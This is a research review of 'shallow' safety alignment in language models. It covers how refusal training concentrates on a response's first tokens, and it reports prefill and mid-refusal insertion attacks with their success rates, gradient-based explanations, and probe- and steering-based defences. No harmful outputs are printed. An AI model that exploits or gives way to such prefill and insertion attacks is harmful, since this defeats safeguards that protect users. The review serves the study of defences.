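These experiments support different parts of the hypothesis. Interventions that supply an opening, or protect one during training, show that the opening strongly affects the rest of the answer. The divergence curve only describes where two models differ, and it includes differences unrelated to safety. Suppose a base model starts its answers with "Here" 95% of the time and "Certainly" 5%, and chat training reverses these rates. The divergence is 2.65, almost the same as in the refusal example, although the model is no safer.

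Some of the decline at later tokens is also unrelated to refusal. *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (2023), which was not about safety, looked up how the base model ranked the token that a chat model preferred at each position. As Qi and colleagues acknowledge, the differences between those two models also fade as an answer gets longer. One likely reason is that a half-finished sentence leaves few sensible continuations, so any two competent models will make similar predictions.

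Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning*, give more direct evidence of this mixture. They counted the tokens at each position that were more probable under a base Llama model than under a chat version. With harmful requests and openings, the count fell from 45 at the start to 35 later. With harmless requests, it fell from 30 to 25. The most frequent of these tokens were punctuation, formatting and common words, not harmful content. The two models came from slightly different releases, Llama 3.1 and Llama 3, which may explain some of the differences.

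The overlap between style and safety recalls the superficial alignment hypothesis, which Zhou and colleagues proposed in 2023. It holds that a model gets most of its knowledge and abilities from pretraining, and that later training mainly teaches it how to present them. According to *What makes Reasoning Models Different?* (2025), the hypothesis grew out of a demonstration that 1,000 carefully chosen examples were enough to turn a base model into an assistant. *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism* (2024) also supports the hypothesis, reporting that base models with examples and hints in the prompt gave answers as similar to those of chat models as the chat models' answers were to each other. But *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) found that style changes could not account for everything, particularly in mathematics.

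The superficial alignment hypothesis concerns what training teaches, while shallow safety alignment concerns where in the answer the effect appears, so neither implies the other. For example, a model could learn only to break off and apologise, but still do so at the 200th token, which would make its alignment superficial but not shallow. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of safety evaluation, makes a similar distinction between localised refusal and safety as a whole. It accepts that the evidence fits the superficial view in selected models, but does not accept that post-training affects only style.

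### Later models

Qi and colleagues' main measurements cover only Llama-2 and Gemma, two early model families. The pattern also appears in Bach and colleagues' measurements of the newer Llama-3.1-8B. On HEx-PHI, the divergence between its base and chat versions fell from about 1.8 at the early tokens to about 0.5 at the later ones.

Llama-2 is also unusually resistant. Using long prefills written for each request, Bach and colleagues got harmful answers from Llama-2-7B-Chat on 23.0% of requests, compared with 85.9% for Qwen2.5-7B, 90.1% for Llama-3.1-8B and 96.1% for Qwen3-8B. So any resistance Llama-2 keeps at later tokens may be weaker in its successors.

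Safety training still has some effect beyond the fourth token. Bach and colleagues changed the decoding of Llama-3.1-8B so that, at every step, it penalised tokens in proportion to how much the base model favoured them over the chat model. This exaggerates whatever safety training changed. After a four-token prefill, the method cut harmful answers from 47.5% to 0.2%, and most benchmark scores moved by less than two points. It could only restore refusal if the two models still differed after the prefill.

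*Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) measured the later tokens more directly, by comparing the probability of each token in an unsafe answer before and after safety training. For the baseline models, the average difference in log-probability across positions 20 to 100 was 3.3. This is equivalent to each token becoming about 27 times less likely, although a few tokens with very large changes could account for much of the average. Training on examples in stages raised the average difference to 9.0.

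These results fit a weaker version of the hypothesis better than the extreme case. Ordinary safety training changes the opening of a response most. It also affects later tokens, but often too little to stop a harmful answer. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026), which studies mathematically why this happens, defines alignment as shallow if the early tokens are well aligned and the late ones stay close to the base model.

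### Models that reason first

In a reasoning model, the first tokens begin a chain of reasoning that can run to thousands of tokens before the reply. Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025), in *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, investigated at what point refusal is determined in such models. They had four open-weight models write five chains of reasoning for each of 1,946 prompts, then drew five replies from every chain. Replies from the same chain varied much less than replies from different chains, so the reasoning affects the outcome, which the prompt alone does not always determine.

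They then restarted two of the models after each successive sentence of the chain, using 32 prompts per model where the choice of chain made the most difference. In DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, the first sentence often determined whether the model complied. For one request, two first sentences with nearly the same meaning led to average compliance scores of 0.00 and 0.98 on a scale from 0 to 1. In gpt-oss-20b, the outcome was determined more gradually. OpenAI trained gpt-oss-20b to reason about its safety rules, whereas the DeepSeek model was trained to imitate a larger model and has no documented safety training.

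*Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* finds that gpt-oss-20b and other models commit earlier to refusing or complying. The study cut each chain of reasoning off after 20% and sampled eight replies. On a scale where 1 means an even split between refusing and complying, the average disagreement was below 0.2, compared with 0.875 for coin flips. Much of the contrast with Yamaguchi and colleagues' results is probably because they selected prompts on which the model was undecided, while this study included many that a model would always refuse or always answer. Still, a fifth of a long chain may be hundreds of tokens, far more than the five that mattered most in Llama-2.

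*Refusal Falls off a Cliff* reports that, inside several partly safety-trained models, signs of refusal stay strong during the reasoning and then drop sharply at the tokens that close it. These models are therefore vulnerable at the start of the final reply as well as at the start of the whole output.

Safety training designed for reasoning can affect much more of the response. In *SAVeR²*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) rewarded models for identifying harmful intent in their reasoning. Divergence from the original model stayed high throughout the response on safety data and stayed low on general data. They call this deep alignment, but their training also teaches a fixed structure of assessing, justifying and refusing. A new structure raises the divergence at every token, whether or not the model could recover from a harmful opening.

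*SHALLOWDEFEND* (Ma, Liu and colleagues, 2026) has a similar weakness but adds interventions. Ma, Liu and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B to write a short assessment of the user's intent and a one-word decision before each reply, then compared them with the same models given only the instructions. They measured the divergence on the original chat model's replies, which contain no assessment or decision. The divergence was spread over the tokens before about the position where the trained model would have written its decision, peaked near there and then faded. The original chat models already had safety training, so the divergence shows the effect of the added training and not of safety training as a whole.

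The interventions are easier to interpret. When Ma and colleagues replaced the assessment and decision with a refusal, the models without the extra training were safe on all 104 held-out attacks. A few words of apology had worked similarly on base models in 2024. Ma and colleagues then inserted the beginning of a harmful reply after the refusal. With only a handful of these tokens, the models without the extra training lost most of their safety. The trained Llama lost its protection more gradually, but the trained Qwen3 did little better than the untrained one as the inserted text grew longer. Ma and colleagues designed their method for attackers who control only the user's messages, and they state that it does not withstand someone who can write as much of the model's reply as they like.

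## Mathematical accounts of why training concentrates on early tokens

Safety training changes a model's first few output tokens much more than its later ones, as the divergence curves show. Qi and colleagues informally attribute this to the example answers used in supervised fine-tuning. People write these answers, and nobody would naturally start to explain how to commit a burglary and then refuse. The examples therefore teach the model to open with a refusal, but not what to do once it has started a harmful answer.

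In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers and training rewards the better ones. An answer that began harmfully and then switched to a refusal would score better than one that continued, so the model could in principle learn to make that switch. But if the model already begins almost every answer to a harmful request with a refusal, training has very few harmful openings from which to teach it.

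An invented model with two choices shows how strong this effect can be. The model starts to comply with probability $q$. Once it has started, it turns back to a refusal with probability $s$, so the chance of a harmful answer is $q(1-s)$. Each probability $p$ comes from an adjustable score $z$, called a logit, by the rule $p=1/(1+e^{-z})$, which has slope $p(1-p)$. Training that lowers the chance of harm changes the two logits in proportion to

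$$\underbrace{q(1-q)(1-s)}_{\text{opening}}\qquad\text{and}\qquad\underbrace{q\,s(1-s)}_{\text{turning back}}$$

With $q=0.5$ and $s=0.1$, the two updates are 0.225 and 0.045, so the opening changes five times as fast. By the time $q$ has fallen to 0.001, the probability of turning back has risen only from 10% to about 29%, and both updates are close to zero. A tester who asks directly then gets a harmful answer 0.07% of the time, but a user who supplies the compliant opening gets one 71% of the time.

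An experiment on a different problem supports the idea that reinforcement learning teaches little about behaviour the model never produces. In *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026), two base models of about 7 billion parameters learned a great deal of harmful exploitation in one training environment, while chat models of the same size learned little or none. The paper attributes this to safety training, which had made harmful behaviour too rare to sample and reinforce. Qi and colleagues' argument applies the same mechanism to good behaviour, which models fail to learn because they rarely produce it. Chat training changes more than safety, so the experiment doesn't isolate safety training as the cause.

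### Autoregressive consistency

The informal explanation doesn't cover direct preference optimization, whose training pairs contain whole harmful answers as the rejected option. Lyu, Jia and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation that covers both this method and supervised fine-tuning in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*. It starts from a language model's tendency to continue whatever text it is given, which they call autoregressive consistency.

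Their formal definition concerns the base model. Take a harmful request $x$ and an answer $y$, which may be a refusal or a harmful answer. The base model has autoregressive consistency if, for any small $\epsilon$, there is a position $t_c$ after which it is nearly certain of every next token:

$$P_{\text{base}}(y_{t+1}\mid x,y_{\le t})>1-\epsilon\qquad\text{for all } t>t_c$$

Training adjusts weights in proportion to a gradient, which measures how much a small change in each weight would change the loss. The gradient is small when the model is nearly certain. With only two possible tokens, the probability $p$ changes with the logit at a rate of $p(1-p)$, which is 0.25 at $p=0.5$, 0.09 at $p=0.9$ and about 0.01 at $p=0.99$. The same change in the logit therefore moves the probability much less when the model is already confident.

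The slope is equally small for a token with probability near zero, but such a token still produces a large update. Supervised fine-tuning minimises $-\ln p$, so the slope is divided by $p$, which leaves a gradient of size $1-p$. This is 0.99 for a token with probability 0.01 and 0.01 for one with probability 0.99. The first word of a refusal is often unlikely under a base model, and the rest of a stock apology is likely after that word, so most of the gradient comes from the first word.

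For a full vocabulary, a matrix called the softmax Jacobian takes the place of the slope. It records how each token's probability responds to each logit. If $p$ is the list of probabilities, the matrix is $A=\operatorname{diag}(p)-pp^{\top}$. Lyu and colleagues bound the sum of its squared entries:

$$\|A\|_F^2\;\le\;1-\sum_i p_i^2\;\le\;1-(1-\epsilon)^2\;<\;2\epsilon$$

To get from logits to weights, they assume that the logits' own gradient never exceeds some constant $C$. Each late token then contributes less than

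$$\frac{C\sqrt{2\epsilon}}{1-\epsilon}$$

to the gradient of the supervised loss. The loss in direct preference optimization compares a refusal with a harmful answer. Its gradient is the difference between the two answers' token gradients, multiplied by a bounded number, so the same limit applies to the late tokens of both.

This covers the first update, and the theorem extends it to a fixed number of updates by induction. If late tokens are nearly certain before an update, their probabilities barely change, so they are still nearly certain before the next one. With small enough steps, the trained model's probabilities for late tokens end up within a chosen distance of the base model's.

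### How much the theorem explains

The assumption of near-certainty is much stronger than the evidence supports. Lyu and colleagues measured the probability that the base versions of Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B assigned to each successive token in 256 refusals and 256 harmful answers. The probability rose sharply after the first few positions, then levelled off near 0.5. They call this a soft version of autoregressive consistency, and point out that 0.5 is high for ordinary language, where many wordings are acceptable.

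The proof doesn't carry over to the soft version. At $\epsilon=0.5$, the bound on $\|A\|_F^2$ is 1, which every probability distribution satisfies. Late tokens also far outnumber early ones. A refusal from Llama-2 can exceed 300 tokens, and if each contributes a gradient of 0.5, together they could far outweigh the first five.

The argument might still hold if the base model already predicts how often each word continues a refusal, even if it isn't certain of every word. Averaged over training examples, the gradient for a logit is the model's probability for that token minus the token's frequency in the examples. Suppose half of all refusals continue with "help" and half with "assist", and the base model gives each word a probability of 0.5. Individual examples then push the model in opposite directions, but their gradients average to zero, so late tokens would need little training.

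Even a repaired theorem would not fully explain why models trained with supervised fine-tuning are vulnerable to prefilling. The late tokens in the training examples all belong to refusals, so larger updates there would mostly teach the model to continue refusals. The examples never show the model a partly written harmful answer like the one a user prefills, as Qi and colleagues point out about the examples people write. The theorem adds most for direct preference optimization, which trains on the late tokens of harmful answers but, on this account, hardly changes their probabilities.

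The theorem also assumes that training succeeds on the early tokens and proves only that the late ones change little. Its limit on step size shrinks as the number of steps grows, which caps how far the weights can move in total. The theorem doesn't cover reinforcement learning, where the training answers change as the model does.

### Harmful text inserted into a refusal

If models tend to continue the text in front of them, harmful text should be able to redirect an answer at any point, not just at the start. To test this, Lyu and colleagues cut off refusals to HEx-PHI requests at a random position, added the opening of a harmful answer and let the model continue. The insertion redirected more than 75% of answers from Llama-2-7B-Chat and Gemma-2-9B. Longer insertions generally worked better, but even ten harmful tokens were often enough to redirect a refusal.

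Lyu and colleagues also compared insertions with ordinary prefills, using a copy of Llama-2-7B-Chat they had further trained on plain refusals. With 25 harmful tokens, the attack succeeded 75.3% of the time when the tokens opened the response and 76.6% when they followed part of a refusal. With 100 tokens, the rates were 84.3% and 85.8%. These differences are within the variation between training runs, so the preceding refusal gave no visible protection.

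The success rates are probably too high. An answer counted as a success if its next 50 tokens contained no phrase from a list of refusals, so a vague continuation or an unusually worded refusal would also count. Using a stricter judge, Qi and colleagues found harmful answers from Llama-2-7B-Chat in 56.1% of cases after a 20-token prefill. But the comparison used the same phrase list for both positions, and Ma and colleagues' similar insertions also removed most of the protection from Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B.

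Lyu and colleagues conclude that depth alone is an incomplete goal for safety training. This is right if depth means the number of output positions that training protects. A model could refuse reliably for its first 100 tokens and still continue from a harmful sentence inserted at the 101st. A user who controls the transcript can insert one there by stopping the model, editing its output and letting it continue.

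The objection is weaker against the original idea of deep alignment, which was about whether a model can still refuse after it has begun to comply. Insertions also require that ability. Training examples should therefore vary where the harmful text appears, and Lyu and colleagues found that training against inserted spans made these insertions much less effective.

The insertion test shows that trained models follow the most recent text, but it doesn't show why training produces this behavior, so it doesn't confirm the theorem. Qi and colleagues' explanation predicts the same result, since people don't write refusals that turn into instructions halfway through, and a model trained by reinforcement rarely generates them.

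### The incomplete-learning account

Bach and colleagues attribute the concentration to token position itself. They argue that later tokens depend on longer contexts, which dilutes the gradient, and that early tokens influence every later prediction while late ones mostly influence only their own. On their account, safety training begins to change the model's preferences but leaves the change incomplete at later positions. They apply this account to supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and direct preference optimization.

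The first part of the argument is doubtful for transformers. A transformer applies the same weights at every position, and the error at a late token passes back through as many layers as the error at an early one. In supervised fine-tuning, the example also supplies the earlier tokens, so the model doesn't have to get them right before it can learn the later ones. The second part is sounder, because computations at early positions do feed into later predictions. But the gradients that reach early positions this way mainly improve the later predictions, so they give little reason to expect the model to learn less about later tokens.

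The argument would also apply to any other training on text. If position alone weakened learning this much, it would be hard to explain how models learn to write long, coherent answers.

Bach and colleagues define a measure of gradient size at each position, but their evidence consists of the divergence between the base and chat models and the counts of tokens more probable under the base model. They interpret these tokens as signs of unfinished learning. However, if training had left a position untouched, the two models would agree exactly there, and no such tokens would exist. The counts therefore reflect how much the models differ, which the divergence already shows.

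### Reinforcement learning and the harm horizon

A gradient analysis of reinforcement learning comes from Young (2026), in *Why Is RLHF Alignment Shallow?*. Training in this analysis lowers the expected harm of an answer, with a penalty for moving away from the base model. Let $h_t$ be the expected harm of the finished answer, given its first $t$ tokens. Young proves that the gradient of expected harm is a sum over positions:

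$$\nabla_\theta\,\mathbb{E}[\text{harm}]=\sum_t\mathbb{E}_{y_{<t}}\Big[\operatorname{Cov}\big(h_t,\;\nabla_\theta\ln P_\theta(y_t\mid y_{<t})\big)\Big]$$

The covariance is large when the choice of the next token affects how harmful the answer will be. If every next token leads to the same expected harm, training provides no signal at that position. The outer average makes the exploration argument exact, because it runs over openings that the model itself generates, and openings it almost never produces contribute almost nothing.

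Young calls the point after which harm no longer depends on further tokens the harm horizon. Beyond it, the gradient of expected harm is exactly zero. Before it, the size of the signal depends on how much each token tells us about the eventual harm, which Young measures as

$$I_t=\mathbb{E}\big[\operatorname{Var}(h_t\mid y_{<t})\big]$$

These quantities add up to the total variance of harm. In the two-choice model with $q=0.5$ and $s=0.1$, the opening accounts for 0.2025, or 82% of the total, and turning back accounts for 0.045. With $q=0.001$ and the same $s$, the opening's share is 90%. Young shows that, under some simplifying assumptions, the divergence from the base model at each position is at most roughly proportional to $I_t$ once training has settled.

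Young's conclusion that standard training cannot produce deep alignment, however well it is done, goes beyond what the theorem shows. A strict horizon requires the first few tokens to completely determine whether the response is harmful, but Llama-2-7B-Chat still avoided a harmful answer in 43% of cases after a 40-token harmful prefill. When a model can still recover from a harmful start, the gradient at later tokens is small but not zero. The two-choice model did learn to recover more often, but too slowly to help much against a prefill.

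Real models also use the same weights at every position, so learning to refuse at the start can change what happens later. Young's appendix allows for this and predicts that late tokens will differ from the base model's, but that the differences will not make the model more likely to return to refusal after a harmful opening. The second half of this prediction doesn't follow from the proof, which concerns an average over answers that the model generates, and a long harmful prefill is not one of them. In Bach and colleagues' decoding experiment, exaggerating the differences between the chat and base models brought refusal back, which suggests otherwise, at least for Llama-3.1-8B after a four-token prefill. Four tokens may still fall within the horizon, so a test with longer prefills would be more informative.

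In this analysis, harm is whatever the reward model measures, and that score may depend largely on how an answer begins. *Shallow Preference Signals* (Qi, Qiu and colleagues, a different group from Qi and Panda's) found that the signal separating preferred answers from rejected ones is often concentrated in the early tokens. If a reward model learns from such data, training may give later tokens little signal even where they affect the real harm.

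Young proposes adding a penalty for failing to turn back from harmful openings drawn from a fixed collection. Because the collection doesn't depend on what the model generates, the signal remains after the model has learned to open with refusals. In the two-choice model with $q=0.001$ and $s=0.1$, a penalty weight of 1 would raise the signal for turning back from 0.00009 to 0.09. The penalty would also move the model further from the base model, which could reduce its fluency or knowledge somewhat. It has to be larger when the base model gives refusal a very low probability, as it may deep into a harmful answer.

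### Refusal as an absorbing state

Kao, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Alignment Depth in Large Language Models*, ask how deep safety training should go. They treat the model as a Markov chain, a system in which the probability of each next state depends only on the current state. A state is the text so far, and each new token moves the model to another state. They start by assuming that refusal is an absorbing state, which the system never leaves once it enters.

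Kao and colleagues then model fine-tuning as repeated small changes to the table of transition probabilities, each making the model more likely to stay in refusal. In their example, a model in a refusal state stays there with probability 0.7, which rises to 0.77 after one update and 0.84 after two. By their theorem, 65 updates are enough to make refusal almost absorbing. Under the same formula, the probability exceeds 1 at the sixth update, so they rescale the table in their numerical experiments.

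This account describes what successful training would achieve but doesn't explain why ordinary training falls short. It assumes that the updates favour refusal, whereas the other accounts address whether real training produces such updates at late positions. A formula for the greatest depth that training can secure requires transition probabilities for every state, and a real model has far too many states to estimate them. The abstract of the later version, *Safety Depth in Large Language Models*, still describes finding the best depth as an open challenge.

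The insertion test shows that the absorbing assumption gives little assurance of continued refusal when the user controls the transcript, because a model might never leave a refusal by itself, but a user can move it directly to another state by inserting text. Kao and colleagues also show mathematically that combining several models can make up for shallow alignment in each, but someone running the models locally can choose to use only one.

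### Where the predictions differ

The accounts differ most clearly on whether a token's position itself makes it hard to train. Bach and colleagues' account predicts that late tokens will be hard to train whatever the examples contain, while the other accounts predict that they will be easy to train once the examples include harmful openings followed by refusals. Training against inserted spans has succeeded, which favours the other accounts.

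The models in Ma and colleagues' study assess a request before deciding whether to answer, and the divergence peaked near that decision instead of at the first token. This fits Young's idea that training changes the tokens where harm is decided, although Ma and colleagues didn't test it.

Training on more varied refusals would further help distinguish the accounts. If Lyu and colleagues are right, refusals that the base model predicts poorly should produce larger updates at late positions. Young's analysis predicts that, in reinforcement learning, varying the wording will make little difference if every version is equally harmless.

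The most direct test would be to measure gradients at each token position during safety training. Qi and colleagues measured gradients while training Llama-2-7B-Chat on harmful answers, and found that they were largest at the first few tokens. But that training removed refusal from a model that had already learned it, so the result doesn't show which tokens' probabilities changed most when the model first learned to refuse.

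## Readings of harmfulness and refusal inside the model

A model that continues a harmful answer may have failed to detect the harm, or may have detected it and continued anyway. Developers would have to train the model to detect harm late in an answer in the first case, but only to connect detection to refusal in the second. Output probabilities can't distinguish these cases, so researchers examine the model's internal activations. Their results mostly support the second explanation, but provide less evidence about why the model continues.

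### Hidden states and linear probes

A language model passes every token through a stack of layers. Each layer produces a list of numbers for each token, called a hidden state, which has 4,096 entries in Llama-3.1-8B. A hidden state depends on its token and the tokens before it, and the model computes the next-token probabilities from the last layer's hidden state.

A linear probe is a simple classifier that reads one property from a hidden state $h$. To detect harmful text, it multiplies each entry by a weight, adds the results and turns the total into a probability:

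$$P(\text{harmful}\mid h)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(w\cdot h+b)}}$$

Researchers fit the weights $w$ and offset $b$ on labelled examples, then test the probe on new ones. They can also find a direction by subtracting the average hidden state for harmless text from the average for harmful text. They can then measure hidden states along this direction, or add it to a hidden state to see whether the model's behaviour changes.

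An accurate probe shows that the hidden state contains the information in an easily readable form, but not that the model's later layers use it.

Models represent harmfulness and refusal as different directions in their hidden states. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (2025) reports that pushing hidden states along the harmfulness direction could make a model treat harmless instructions as harmful, while pushing them along the refusal direction tended to produce a refusal without changing the model's judgment of the instruction. A model could therefore judge an instruction harmful and still not refuse it.

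*HARC* (Chua, Wu and colleagues, 2026) looked for this in answers to disguised requests, using Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. Rewording a harmful request or hiding it in code could keep the harmfulness reading low at first, but the reading rose once the model was writing the harmful answer. It reached the level of openly harmful requests when the request was reworded, and a more moderate level when the request was hidden in code.

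### Probing at a re-inserted header

In *Any-Depth Alignment*, Zhang, Estornell and colleagues (2025) tested whether a probe could detect harm at any point in an answer. They used 30,000 conversations for training and 3,000 for testing, a third of them harmful, and stopped each answer every 25 tokens up to 500. At each stop, they read the hidden state of the last answer token, then inserted a new assistant header after the unfinished answer and read the hidden state there.

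Probes at the inserted header were more than 99.5% accurate in every model family, including Llama, Gemma, Mistral and gpt-oss. Probes at the last answer token were much less accurate. In Llama-3.1-8B, the word "assistant" in the header gave some of the clearest readings, and that word alone worked far better than a line break.

One likely reason is that the header is always the same text, so differences between its hidden states can only come from the preceding conversation. The hidden state of an answer token also reflects the token itself and whatever grammar and subject matter help predict the next one. In addition, the header comes just before the first word of a reply, where safety training has taught the model to choose between answering and refusing.

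*Why Safeguarded Ships Run Aground?* (Leong, Yin and colleagues, 2025) gives causal evidence that refusal depends on the template region. In six safety-trained models, attention (the mechanism that moves information between positions) shifted from the instruction towards the template when the request was harmful. The researchers then ran each model on a harmful request and replaced some of its internal values with values from a harmless request of the same length. Replacing values at the template positions moved the model strongly towards compliance, even when they changed only a few attention heads, the individual units of attention. The same intervention at the instruction positions had little effect.

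The instruction still matters, because the template positions had already collected information from it before the replacement. The experiment shows that the model's initial decision relies mostly on this summary. When Leong and colleagues kept the template replacements in place while the model wrote its answer, attacks succeeded about as often as specialised jailbreaks, or more often. This helps explain why omitting the chat template weakened refusal in the *ChatBug* experiments.

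Harmfulness information extends beyond the header. Leong and colleagues found that middle-layer probes trained at the template also worked fairly well on the first 50 tokens of Llama-3-8B's answers.

The header signal, which Zhang and colleagues call the model's "innate" safety, may depend little on safety training. Their probe still detected nearly all harmful prefills in a DeepSeek model that rarely refused, and about 90% in a copy of Gemma-2-9B that they had fine-tuned on harmful answers. Pretraining alone might teach a model to distinguish bomb-making instructions from a recipe. Running the same probes on base models would help show whether the signal comes from pretraining.

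### The fading refusal signal

Yang, Zhao and Li (2026), in *J-Anchor*, followed harmfulness and refusal separately through a prefill. They used a recent tool called the Jacobian lens, which estimates how a small change to a hidden state would affect the words the model goes on to produce. For layer $\ell$, it averages this effect over many texts:

$$J_\ell=\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h^{\text{final}}_{t'}}{\partial h^{\ell}_{t}}\right],\qquad t'\ge t$$

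Here $h^{\ell}_t$ is the hidden state of layer $\ell$ at position $t$, and $h^{\text{final}}_{t'}$ is the last layer's hidden state at position $t'$, which is either $t$ or a later position. $J_\ell$ associates each word in the vocabulary with a direction in layer $\ell$'s hidden states. Yang and colleagues combined the directions for words such as "sorry" and "cannot" into a refusal measure, and those for words such as "illegal" and "dangerous" into a harmfulness measure.

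They scored each hidden state by its alignment $c$ with a direction, then compared the result with 500 harmless prompts and their answers:

$$z=\frac{c-\mu}{\sigma}$$

The mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ come from the harmless examples, so a score of 0 is average for harmless text and a score of 2 is two standard deviations above that average.

The table shows average scores in one layer of Llama-3.1-8B for 572 harmful requests, all with the same short prefill. The attack succeeded on 383 of them.

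| Signal | Start of prefill | End of prefill | While generating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal, attack succeeded | 1.57 | 0.72 | 0.23 |
| Refusal, attack failed | 2.16 | 1.66 | 1.58 |
| Harmfulness, attack succeeded | 1.55 | 1.30 | 1.15 |
| Harmfulness, attack failed | 1.56 | 1.57 | 1.80 |

In successful attacks, the refusal signal fell by more than half during the prefill, while the harmfulness signal fell by about a sixth. Yang and colleagues say that the refusal signal reaches the level seen for harmless requests by the end of the prefill, but in these figures it comes close only during generation. The harmfulness signal stayed detectable on average, though its standard deviation during generation was about 1, so it was near the harmless level for some requests.

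### What the signals can't show about cause

The requests that resisted the attack already had a higher refusal score at the start of the prefill. Perhaps the model refuses some requests more strongly from the outset, which would explain both the higher scores and the failed attacks. We therefore can't conclude that the prefill succeeds because it erodes the refusal signal.

The refusal measure is also close to the outcome it is supposed to explain. It tracks how strongly a hidden state leads towards words like "sorry", so a model that is writing a refusal will score high. A high harmfulness score may mean only that the text concerns crime or danger, not that the model represents answering as wrong.

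A signal that a probe reads easily may have little or no effect on what the model does. G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, found a clear internal signal of how uncertain a model was about its next token, but changing it hardly altered that uncertainty. The uncertainty did shift when they changed a related signal, which tracked how surprising the latest token was.

Intervening on refusal gives better evidence. When Yang and colleagues pushed the hidden states of Llama-3.1-8B towards refusal, attack success on StrongREJECT requests with the short prefill fell from 65.2% to 1.0%. The same procedure with random directions reduced it only to 49.5%. In Gemma-4-E4B, however, random directions worked almost as well as refusal directions, so it seems that disturbing the hidden states is enough to stop that model from giving harmful answers.

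These interventions show that strengthening the refusal signal can stop an attack, but not that the signal's natural decline lets the attack succeed. A strong enough push towards refusal might stop a harmful answer whatever had caused it. The pushes were also larger than needed to restore the signal. For most models, Yang and colleagues aimed for three times the score at the original header, so a request that scored 3.55 there, the average for failed attacks, would get a target of at least 10.65. Returning the signal only to its undisturbed level would test the explanation better.

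### Whether models recognise supplied text

A model might recognise that an answer is harmful without recognising that someone else began it. Nguyen, Ahmed and Kim tested this on ten open-weight models of 3 to 70 billion parameters in *Can LLMs Reliably Self-Report Adversarial Prefills, and How?* (2026). After each model continued a harmful prefill, they asked it, "Did you mean to say that, or was it an accident?"

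On requests where the prefill had changed whether the model refused, the models said they had meant the answer 25.3% of the time on average. This figure alone doesn't show recognition, since a model might disown everything it is asked about. Nguyen, Ahmed and Kim therefore subtracted it from the rate for answers without a prefill:

$$\Delta=P(\text{claims answer}\mid\text{no prefill})-P(\text{claims answer}\mid\text{prefill})$$

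The gap was largest for Qwen3-14B, at 74.1 percentage points, but even that model claimed 12.7% of its prefilled answers. In models of 3 or 4 billion parameters, the gap was small or reversed.

The result depended heavily on the question. When asked whether anyone had tampered with the response, Qwen3 models with at least 8 billion parameters almost always answered no, whether or not the response contained a prefill. A model that could identify where the text came from should not disown it when asked one question and deny tampering when asked the other.

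The models' judgments seem to depend more on the answer's content than on its origin. When Llama models disowned an answer, about half of their explanations cited a policy or ethical guideline, and about half of Gemma's described a failure of its safety protocols. After a harmless prefill, the gap disappeared in the Qwen models. It remained in the Gemma models, but that prefill was unrelated to the user's request, so they may have been responding to the mismatch.

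Removing the refusal direction from the weights of six models brought the gap to within six points of zero. Removing random directions also narrowed the gap in some models, and in Qwen3-14B it did so by about as much as removing the refusal direction. The difference was clearest in Gemma-3-27B, where the gap was 17.6 points after removing random directions and 2.4 after removing the refusal direction. Self-reports therefore appear to depend largely, but not entirely, on refusal.

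*Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* avoided this confusion by using harmless preferences, such as a choice between two kinds of video game. Across eight models, the ability to detect inserted text barely correlated (0.08) with the tendency to return to the model's usual preference. A model that abandons a harmful prefill may therefore not have detected that someone else wrote it.

G. and Lindsey found that chat models made more confident predictions when reading their own answers than when reading other models' answers to the same questions. The difference was near zero in models of about 2 billion parameters and clearest at about 70 billion. Explicit reports of a prefill seemed to come from a different mechanism, which may be why a model can respond differently to its own text without being able to say reliably whose text it is reading.

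### Two defences that use the signals

Both versions of Any-Depth Alignment check an answer at regular intervals while the model writes it. The first makes a temporary copy of the conversation, inserts an assistant header and lets the model write up to 20 more tokens. If these contain a refusal, the software stops the answer and returns the refusal. The second runs the linear probe at the inserted header and stops the answer if the probe detects harm.

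Zhang and colleagues tested both methods on Gemma-2-9B with harmful prefills of 500 tokens. Without a defence, the model refused at most 1.3% of requests on any of four benchmarks, and a version trained to return to refusal did so for 47% to 61%. Re-inserting the header raised refusals to between 79.2% and 93.6%, and the probe raised them to at least 99.7%. On XSTest, a set of harmless requests with alarming words, the header check wrongly stopped 6.2% of answers and the probe 0.4%. The probe added only about 25 milliseconds per check.

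J-Anchor instead changes the hidden states as the model reads the prefill and writes its answer. It first measures refusal and harmfulness at the original header, before the prefill. If the scores are high enough, it sets a target for each refusal direction $i$:

$$z_i^{*}=\rho\,\max(z_{\text{refusal},i},\;z_{\text{harmfulness}})$$

The constant $\rho$ is 2 or 3, depending on the model. At each prefilled token, J-Anchor raises any refusal score that is below its target to that target. It continues to raise scores during generation whenever one falls below its level at the original header.

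Yang and colleagues compared all three defences. Each cell below gives the attack success rate on StrongREJECT with a 500-token prefill, then the share of XSTest requests refused without a prefill according to two judges, WildGuard and DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

| Model | No defence | Header re-insertion | Header probe | J-Anchor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 90.4% / 7.6% / 6.8% | 6.4% / 40.8% / 11.6% | 0.3% / 8.4% / 6.8% | 0.3% / 7.6% / 7.2% |
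| Gemma-4-E4B | 92.3% / 12.0% / 9.2% | 0.3% / 37.6% / 18.8% | 8.9% / 60.4% / 12.8% | 0.0% / 16.0% / 15.6% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 91.7% / 6.0% / 4.4% | 0.0% / 48.0% / 20.4% | 1.3% / 40.8% / 4.8% | 0.0% / 6.4% / 6.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | 90.7% / 4.0% / 2.8% | 14.7% / 25.6% / 12.4% | 0.0% / 21.2% / 3.2% | 11.5% / 5.6% / 5.2% |

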